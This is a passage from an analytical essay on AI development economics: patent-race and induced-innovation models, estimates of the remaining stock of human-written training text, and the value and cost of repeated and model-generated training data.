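Neither model explains why a laggard would quit, because in both, past research has no effect on a firm's current chances, so nobody can get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which experience accumulates. It assumes that the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay in to the end. If the follower can never overtake, even a tiny head start decides the race. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile whatever the other firm does, and the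 follower will then have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at once.

Followers have a reason to continue if they can overtake the leader. That is possible when research has several stages and a lucky follower can finish one first, or when firms learn about each other's spending only after a delay. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly tied, and the others drop out if one gets far enough ahead. In a laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was indeed highest when the players were tied.

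A substitute can let a trailing developer overtake the leader. A developer with fewer chips may catch up by finding a better algorithm, as Chinese developers have tried to do under chip export controls. Buying chips at the leader's pace would leave the developer behind. If it could advance only by buying more of the same equipment, it would have much less reason to keep competing.

These models are not suited to precise forecasts. Thompson and Kuhn point out that predictions about patent races vary widely with the initial conditions, market power and available information. Recent work on AI adds a risk of disaster that all developers share. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in Fudenberg and Koh's model a low risk sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out, while hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. The break-even condition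 includes only the developer's own costs, so it can favor a substitute whose risks fall mainly on others.

### When scarcity directs invention

A developer can also invent a substitute. John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in relative prices encourages invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive" (quoted in Acemoglu 2014, *Localized and Biased Technologies*). This idea, called induced innovation, suggests that expensive memory chips should lead developers to build models that need less memory.

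Developers also have a reason to invent for the inputs they have in abundance. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes a price effect, which favors inventions for scarce inputs, from a market size effect, which favors inventions for abundant ones. An invention that makes chips 10% more productive is worth more to a developer with a million chips than to one with a thousand.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect wins. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, derives a formula for the long run. In its simplest case, where past inventions help research on both inputs equally, the productivity of input Z relative to input L is proportional to

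(Z/L)^(σ−1)

Suppose chips become ten times as plentiful relative to text. With σ = 0.7, invention shifts towards text, whose relative productivity doubles. With σ = 2, the relative productivity of chips rises tenfold. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel out.

Model size and text are gross complements, so by this reasoning a shortage of text should lead to methods that get more out of each token. If these methods work, bigger models become worth training again and demand for chips rises. It is unknown whether a shortage of research labor or compute would have a similar effect, because Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ lie on both sides of 1.

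Acemoglu's model describes a whole economy in which specialized firms sell technology to many users, so it is only a rough guide to a developer that invents mainly for itself. It also assumes that a separate supply of scientists does the inventing, but Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, stresses that researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms. A chip shortage therefore gives a developer more reason to look for compute-saving methods but also makes them harder to find.

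### What happens when rivals do the same thing

A cheap substitute may not stay cheap if rival developers want it too. When supply takes years to expand, extra spending mostly raises prices, as it did in the memory market in 2026. In the invented example, each of two evenly matched developers would pay up to $250 million for the faster tasks, so a supplier with no competitors could raise its price from $240 million to almost $250 million and still sell to both. Each developer therefore has a reason to buy early or demand exclusivity, for instance in contracts for RL tasks.

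Other workarounds lose their value because rivals copy them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law cannot stop methods and know-how from spreading as researchers change jobs. Suppose the $200 million advantage in the example builds up evenly over a year. If the rival catches up after three months, the advantage is only $50 million. For evenly matched developers, the faster option is then worth $175 million, so neither should pay $240 million for it. A signed power contract is much harder to copy than an algorithm, so a developer might prefer the contract even if the algorithm would save more money. A developer that is behind may do best to let the leader pay to find new methods and then copy them.

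Even if nobody copies anything and prices stay the same, each developer's spending can cancel the other's lead. If each pays the $240 million, each receives its tasks six months earlier, which is worth $150 million, but neither gets ahead. Both are then $90 million worse off than if both had waited. Neither can safely wait alone, because it would then arrive second. Similarly, in Loury's model each firm spends more than is best for the group because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances.

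The spending still gets customers better models sooner, and several independent attempts are more likely to produce a success than one. Scherer notes that inventions usually benefit society more than their inventors, so the number of attempts that is best for society is higher than the number that is most profitable. But the attempts have to differ. He simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 possible payoffs, and about 36 of every 100 throws hit a payoff that an earlier throw had hit. Rivals who all pursue the same approach will duplicate even more of each other's work.

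### Are developers really racing?

Developers pay for speed. According to Epoch AI, xAI first tried to arrange to train its model Grok 3 on Oracle's cloud service, then chose to acquire its own chips to train and release the model sooner. The memory agreements and the data center xAI built in 122 days fit the same pattern.

But haste is weak evidence of rivalry, because even a monopolist would hurry to get power to a site where its chips sit idle. To show that rivalry matters, one would need evidence that developers pay more to get power a month sooner than that month's sales and the use of otherwise idle equipment are worth, or that they speed up when a competitor announces an earlier date. A developer's statement that it must move fast would not show which motive it has, and may also be aimed at investors or regulators.

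Epoch AI's case for a slowdown would hold even if rivalry were intense. Because returns on very large investments are uncertain, it expects investors to expand compute about tenfold at a time and check the results before funding the next step. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Each step also takes longer to build than the last. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but after accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035.

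This argument's weakest assumption is that investors will wait for results. An investor who fears that a rival will take the market may fund the next step before the last one has paid off. Epoch AI accepts that better benchmarks could give earlier signs of success, and concedes that there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. So far, the growth of the largest data centers has not slowed as predicted.

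Training runs could keep growing for a while even if the buildout slowed. Epoch AI thinks developers could increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking compute from other uses. That would leave less compute for experiments, making it harder to find algorithms that could make up for the missing chips.

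## How much human text is left and how far it stretches

AI developers have to rely mostly on text people have already written, because commissioning new writing on a large scale would be too expensive. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, also estimated how much text already exists, and revised that estimate heavily in 2024.

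### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Nobody publishes a count of the pages on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred one from search results. If a word appears in 1% of a large sample of web pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to estimate that the average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. Multiplying this by the median page count gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each factor, gives 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

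Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other researchers' filtering experiments that 10% to 40% of this text is worth training on once duplicates are removed. If 20% is usable, about 100 trillion tokens remain. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the revision treats as multiplying the stock by two to five. In a summary under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

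Roughly two thirds of the estimated 300 trillion tokens comes from training on the same text more than once, so adding further passes to that figure counts the repetition twice. The estimate also covers everything in Google's index, while Common Crawl holds only about 130 trillion tokens before filtering. A developer without its own web crawler may have closer to 26 trillion usable tokens than 100 trillion.

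### When training sets would reach the limit

The largest known training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a projection based on compute. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6 × N × D becomes

D = √(20/6 × C)

By this rule, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock they expect by then. Their median date for a single training run to use the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Even large errors in the stock estimate would move the date only modestly, because if data use grows 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text would last less than three years longer.

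Training small models on extra text to save inference compute matters about as much. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that few deployed models stick to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At five times that ratio, the same training compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which brings the date when human text is used up forward to 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, it uses ten times as much text, and the date becomes 2025.

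The forecast has already changed once. According to its authors, the 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, though Fortune (2024) gave the earlier date as 2026. The forecast changed because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, and because repeating text did little harm.

### What developers have disclosed

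Several developers have since published the size of their training sets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) each give the developer's own total for a 2026 model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for two 2025 models.

| Model | Year | Tokens in training, before fine-tuning |
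|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 6.1 trillion |

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) mentions a larger training set, 36 trillion tokens for a multilingual model. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The multilingual model is above that trend, all the 2026 models in the table are well below the trend, and none of these models comes close to 300 trillion tokens.

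These developers do train on extra text. Trinity Large uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, so its training text came to about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. That is 65 times the usual ratio, although researchers measured the usual ratio on models that use all their parameters. The training run still took only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

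The developers with the most compute would run out of human text first, and they tend to keep secret how much text they train on, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues used GPT-4's estimated compute to infer that it was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same compute would imply 130 trillion. Outsiders also don't know how often these developers repeat their text, or how much of it is model-generated. The disclosed figures rule out the 2025 date for the models in the table, but they don't show whether a leading developer will run out in 2028.

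### Filtering and filling

Some kinds of text are scarcer than others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medicine as acutely scarce. Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion unique tokens. They trained on their code 2.3 times and their science and technical text 2.1 times, but left 29% of their multilingual web text unused. They evidently preferred repeating good text to using everything they had.

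Better filters can recover text that cruder ones discard. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on Wikipedia entries and model-labeled pages, that finds useful facts in pages of middling or low quality. The model's developers also got 28% more unique code tokens from fresh copies of code-hosting sites and more web pages containing code.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) compared several of these choices by training models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each. Keeping only the quarter of the text that another model predicted best, and training on it nearly twice, improved results, but removing duplicates and repeating the remaining text four times did not. Replacing up to half of the natural-language text with Python code did not hurt performance on language tasks, which in effect doubles the supply of text.

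### What a repeated token is worth

The same researchers measured the value of repetition directly. They trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and assumed that every further pass over the text adds a fixed fraction less than the one before. That leads to a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), and R* is a constant, fitted at 15.387756. For four passes, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.39) is 0.823. Subtracting 0.823 from 1 and multiplying the result by 15.39 gives 2.73. Adding 1 for the first pass gives 3.73, so the text is worth 3.73 times its size.

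| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Average value of a token processed, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.73 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | approaches 0 |

By this formula, Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens were worth about 23.5 trillion fresh ones, so its developers lost almost nothing by repeating.

Direct evidence supports the result for four passes. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. I would put less weight on the result for 40 passes.

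The formula cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs where they saw this happen. Models that made 44 passes through their training text did much worse than the formula predicts.

### Fixed text and abundant compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get if text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens from the web. With standard settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

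Much of the trouble came from too little weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the customary one. With it, results kept improving as models grew, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped more. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters matched the effect of having 3.75 times as much text. The paper's main figure, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, avoids most of it. A single distilled model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the gain from eight models of its size.

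These savings take an enormous amount of compute. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times that size and was trained on eight passes through the data. In the same proportions, a developer with 10 trillion tokens would need a model with 70 trillion parameters and about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the largest run that Villalobos and colleagues expected for 2028. That run would achieve the twofold saving, not the fivefold one. Kim and colleagues tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, so applying their results to a leading model is also an extrapolation.

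Their method may be more useful for specialized text, which is scarcer. They continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, and eight such models together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. The usual method scored 39.2% with the full 73 billion tokens.

In a 2026 successor, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Besides the normal text, each model saw a copy with random tokens hidden, which makes memorizing harder. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, a smaller gain than the earlier paper found.

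*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, outperform ordinary models when training text is scarce. Xu and colleagues tested this at 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the earlier advantage arose because the ordinary model had been badly tuned.

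Villalobos and colleagues calculated that once the public text is used up, developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens and gain as much as they would from a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text, though this would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Their calculation used the loss formula that adds separate penalties for model size and data, in which a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a shortage hurt large models more, so the calculation is probably too optimistic.

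### Speech, private messages and conversations with chatbots

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. If all of it were continuous speech at 160 words a minute, transcripts of ten years of uploads would come to about 30 trillion tokens. That is more than Beam's training set, but a small addition to the 510 trillion tokens of raw text on the indexed web. The usable total would be lower, because much of the video would be music, silence or duplicates.

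Private text is far more plentiful than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about the same. The platform figure is very rough, since scaling up from Facebook gives 3,000 trillion tokens and scaling up from Reddit gives 140 trillion. Even if the estimates are right, using all this text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and no single developer could get all of it, because competing companies own the platforms.

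Developers already have their own users' conversations, which rivals can't crawl. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. If users typed one word for every ten they got back, that would be about 4.6 trillion tokens of human text a year. That is a modest amount, but it shows what people want and which answers didn't help them.

### What text costs

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that website owners had within a year closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of its most important sources. A page can stay in Google's index while its owner blocks AI crawlers, so the stock estimate includes text that developers may no longer collect freely.

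Licenses and settlements give a rough idea of the price of text. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit holds about 600 billion tokens, so the price is about $100 per million tokens per year of access. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 a book. Books in a sample that Villalobos and colleagues examined averaged 140,000 tokens, which puts the settlement at about $21,000 per million tokens. The settlement paid for past copying, not a license, so it reflects the cost of legal risk more than the market price of books.

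Repetition is much cheaper than either. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on a million tokens costs about $11 in computing time if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The fourth pass over a text is worth about 85% as much as fresh text, so that pass costs roughly $13 for the equivalent of a million fresh tokens. At these prices, a developer should repeat the text it has before licensing more of the same kind, and pay mainly for text that is different.

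## Training text written by models

A developer that has used up its best text can have a language model write more. This synthetic data costs far less than licensed text and offers more variety than another pass over the same pages. Variety is especially valuable for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Repetition starts to hurt these models after about two passes, according to *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026).

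A model cannot discover facts about the world by writing. Anything new and true in its text has to come from a document in its prompt, its earlier training, or a program that checks its answers. The methods differ mainly in which of these they rely on.

### Rephrasing existing documents

In the most common method, a developer has a small model rewrite a web page, for example as clear prose or as questions and answers, and adds the result to the training text. The rewrite contains no new facts, but it helps because a model does not absorb everything on a page in one pass, and repeating the same page partly teaches it the exact wording. According to Tramel, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, found that training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

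For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, and measured how well each trained model predicted human-written text from 15 collections. Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on the originals. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much text to reach the same loss as models trained on the originals. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%.

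The original pages were unfiltered, so the rewriting also dealt with low-quality text, which an ordinary quality filter does with less computation. A developer that already filters its text well should expect a smaller gain.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, shows how much the measured benefit of synthetic data depends on the dataset it is compared with. The study presents BeyondWeb, a method that rewrites good web pages in many formats. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the result of 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, so training was 7.7 times faster. Compared with Nvidia's rephrased dataset, training was 2.7 times faster. Part of the 7.7-fold speedup comes from choosing better pages to rewrite. DatologyAI sells this kind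 of data preparation, so it has an interest in reporting large gains.

### Prompts, generators and sources

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, varied one part of the procedure for generating training text at a time in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They usually trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them generated, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. Training on the best ordinary web dataset gave an average score of 13.8.

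The instruction made a large difference. Turning pages into mathematical word problems raised the average to 15.3, and turning them into tables raised it to 14.8. Rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia gave an average of 13.1, lower than that of the web text alone.

A bigger generator hardly helped, since reformatting a page is much easier than knowing what is on it. With the word-problem instruction, a generator of 270 million parameters scored 13.8, one of a billion scored 15.3, and one of 27 billion scored 14.8. Kang and colleagues saw gains up to a larger size, with an 8-billion-parameter generator beating a 3-billion one, but they also found no benefit from going up to 70 billion.

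Rewriting low-quality pages also helped. Models trained entirely on high-quality pages scored 11.8. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of those pages with rewritten low-quality ones, the score rose to 13.0. Rewriting could considerably enlarge the usable stock of human text, since Villalobos and colleagues excluded most web text from their estimate of that stock as not worth training on.

Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80% generated text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The most likely reason is that Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict human writing, while many of Niklaus and colleagues' tests consist of questions, which resemble the generated text. Text in table form raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test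 of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, from 9.3 to 7.7.

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that the best mixture of generated and other text also depends on scale. The compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude with text quality, so the usual ratio of 20 may not apply to a corpus of largely generated text. Kang and colleagues' larger models tolerated less generated text than their smaller ones, so a leading developer can't simply copy the recipe that works best for a billion-parameter model.

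### Rewriting what the model has not yet learned

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested how far rewriting can extend a fixed supply of text. They gave each model only a tenth of the text it would get under the 20-to-1 ratio, roughly the shortage they expect the next generation of leading models to face.

In Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, the model trains on the original pages and a first set of rewrites until it stops improving on a reference set of language tasks. They then use reinforcement learning to retrain the generator that wrote the rewrites, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the page, and producing text that would still teach the model something. To estimate how much the text would teach, they briefly train a copy of the model on the reference set and measure how far its loss on the rewritten text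 falls. A large fall suggests that the text and the reference set teach similar things. The generator then rewrites the original pages again, and the model resumes training on the original pages and all the rewrites.

Yu and Xiong express the results in effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same test scores in a single training pass.

| Model size | Human text available | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Ratio | Accuracy: repetition / SynPro / fresh text |
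|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 | 46.8% / 50.3% / 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 | 51.7% / 55.8% / 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 | 54.5% / 58.6% / 57.8% |

The two larger models did better with SynPro than with the same number of fresh tokens. Much of this advantage probably comes from practice with questions, which the reference set also rewards, since rewritten pages are unlikely to hold more information than new ones. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro beat fresh text by 5 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, but lost by 3 points on HellaSwag. Format doesn't explain all of SynPro's gain over repetition, however, because SynPro also lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 2.86 to 2.77.

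The ratios are less precise than they look because accuracy rises slowly with more text. At the smallest size, accuracy differs by less than one point between 34 billion and 48 billion effective tokens.

Some information also came from outside the pages, because the generator was an existing billion-parameter model with much broader training. When Yu and Xiong instead built a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, the ratio fell only from 5.2 to 4.8, which suggests that the generator's extra knowledge mattered little. Even then, other companies' models helped judge the rewrites. Without the reinforcement learning, the ratio dropped to 2.1, so the judging may matter more than the writing.

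### Writing textbooks from scratch

A generator can also write without a source page. The developer gives it a topic, an audience and a format, and it writes a chapter. Almost all the new information comes from the generator's own training, so this is largely a form of distillation. A small developer can gain a great deal by distilling a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model has none to distill, though rivals' models with different strengths might help.

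Microsoft's Phi models made the method famous. Tramel recounts that Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens of generated textbooks and rivaled models ten times its size at programming. Later Phi models mixed web text back in. Someone has to list the subjects a generator should write about, whereas the web already covers rare subjects that nobody would think to list.

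Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Training on these chapters alone gave much worse results than training on ordinary web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. For small models and small amounts of data, the best share of textbooks was often under 5%.

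DatologyAI's study suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with the generator's knowledge. Simple summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia, a public collection of 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. Tramel reports average scores of 46.7% for summaries and 47.1% for Cosmopedia. If summaries work nearly as well, a developer has little reason to pay for a large model to write new pages.

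### Linking related documents

Ordinary training treats each document separately, although a research paper and the program that implements it have a great deal in common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, at Apple and Stanford, tried to exploit these connections in three steps:

1. They search the training set for pairs of similar documents.
2. They train a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
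3. They give that model documents from the training set and add the new documents it writes to the training text.

This method gets its new information from the relationships between documents the developer already has. It doesn't rely on a stronger model to write the text, so a leading developer could use it too. The model picks out an idea from a seed document and writes something new about it, rather than only paraphrasing the document.

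In the smallest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, with only 10 billion tokens of human text available. Repeating the human text 20 times gave an average accuracy of 47.7% on question-answering tests. Replacing 75 billion of the repeated tokens with generated ones added 2.3 percentage points, while using 200 billion tokens of unique human text added 5.5. The generated text therefore provided 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much human text.

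With a trillion training tokens and 50 billion tokens of human text, the method achieved 49% of the possible gain at 3 billion parameters and 58% at 6 billion. These percentages would be lower against a full trillion unique tokens, but Yang and colleagues had only 482 billion for the comparison. At predicting web text, the 3-billion-parameter model achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

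All runs within an experiment trained on the same number of tokens, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to write the new documents. In the smallest experiment, writing 75 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model adds about an eighth to the training compute.

### Problems with checked solutions

For code and mathematics, a developer can use a program to check what the generator writes. The generator writes a problem and several solutions, the program runs the code or compares the final answer with a known one, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass. The program adds information because it can pick out a correct solution even when the generator usually gets the problem wrong.

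If a share p of the generator's solutions to a problem is correct, a pass from a reliable checker conveys log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit for a problem the generator solves half the time and about ten bits for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Correct solutions to harder problems are therefore more informative, but they take more attempts to produce.

Hard problems also need a more accurate checker. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator gets 20% of easier problems right, 83% of the solutions that pass are correct. If it gets only 1% of harder problems right, 17% of the solutions that pass are correct, so most of those added to the training set are wrong.

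Tramel describes several versions of the method for code. For Phi-4, Microsoft started with existing programs, had a model write the problem each one solves, and kept only the pairs that matched. Nvidia has translated programs from one language to another, so it can test the results by running them. Essays, medical advice and history have no comparable test. Developers can also reuse successful runs by AI agents as training text if they have an environment that scores the runs reliably.

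Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how long training on such problems keeps improving models in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. Their system, SynthLLM, picks out concepts from several mathematical web pages, combines them into new questions, and has open models write the answers. New information comes from the pages and from the models that write the answers. Qin and colleagues continued training three existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. The 3-billion-parameter model then solved 60.0% of the problems in MATH, a standard test, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3%.

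They fitted the error rate with this formula:

error = E + B/(P + D^β)

D is the number of generated tokens, P represents what the model had already learned, and E is the error that remains no matter how much text the model gets. The fitted curves for both models flatten near 300 billion tokens, at about 81% accuracy.

That figure is 67 times the largest amount tested, and the curves give a reason to doubt it. At a trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model reaches 83.1% and overtakes the 8-billion one, at 82.6%, though it is hard to see why the smaller model would end up better at mathematics. The curves do support the narrower conclusion that gains were still predictable at 4.5 billion tokens. The experiment covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of general text.

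### Which models train on generated text

Several developers disclose that they use generated text, but few say how much. According to Tramel, Phi-4 got about 40% of its training text from a stock of about 400 billion generated tokens. Tramel puts the amount for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the trillions of tokens. DatologyAI's study lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it, but gives no amounts for them.

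The clearest disclosure concerns Arcee AI's Trinity models. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a corpus of more than 10 trillion generated tokens and 10 trillion web tokens. If Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens had the same proportions, about half were human text. Published training set sizes can therefore overstate how fast developers are using up human writing.

### The compute bill

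Generated text replaces scarce human text with inference compute. Tramel adds the two costs together:

C = 6 × N × D + 2 × G × S

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, G is the number of active parameters in the generator, and S is the number of tokens it writes. A generator with 10 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so generating them adds about 3% to the training compute.

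The true share is higher. Reading a source page takes about as much compute per token as writing one, so rewriting pages at their original length doubles the generator's share to about 7% of training compute. If the developer also discards three quarters of the output, the share rises to 27%.

Generation also uses chips less efficiently, because a model has to finish each token before it starts the next. Niklaus and colleagues published the time they needed for FinePhrase, their dataset of rewritten web pages, along with figures for earlier datasets. The last column assumes an H100 costs $2 an hour.

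| Dataset | Generator | Tokens written | H100 hours | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | $0.06 |
| SYNTH | specially trained models | 80 billion | 4,000 | $0.10 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over $0.80 |
| REWIRE | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | $1.76 |

The FinePhrase generator wrote about 9,200 tokens per second on each chip. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, it used about 3% of an H100's maximum computing speed. The figure is about 4% for REWIRE and about 30% for training runs. At these rates, generating the trillion tokens in the example would take 23% to 32% as many chip-hours as training on them, even if the developer kept every token.

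Generating text can take a lot of chip time relative to training a sparse model, which needs little compute for its size. DatologyAI's study found little benefit from generators above 3 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter generator would need 6 × 10²² FLOP to write Trinity's 10 trillion tokens. That is under 5% of Trinity Large's training compute, but generation would take the equivalent of perhaps 30% to 45% of its training chip-hours.

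Generated text still costs much less than licensed text. Per token, REWIRE, the most expensive dataset in the table, cost less than 2% of what Google pays Reddit for a year's access. Prices should fall further as chips improve, although Tramel's estimates look optimistic. He estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator on current H100s costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens, but FinePhrase cost about $60 per billion with a generator little more than half that size.

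A developer short of chips may still do better to repeat its existing text a few times first, but the extra compute is usually worthwhile for one short of good text. Tramel calculated that a model trained on BeyondWeb's text matched the RedPajama result with 17% of the compute, including the compute used to generate the text.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each one trains on the previous one's output, an effect called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later models write increasingly uniform text.

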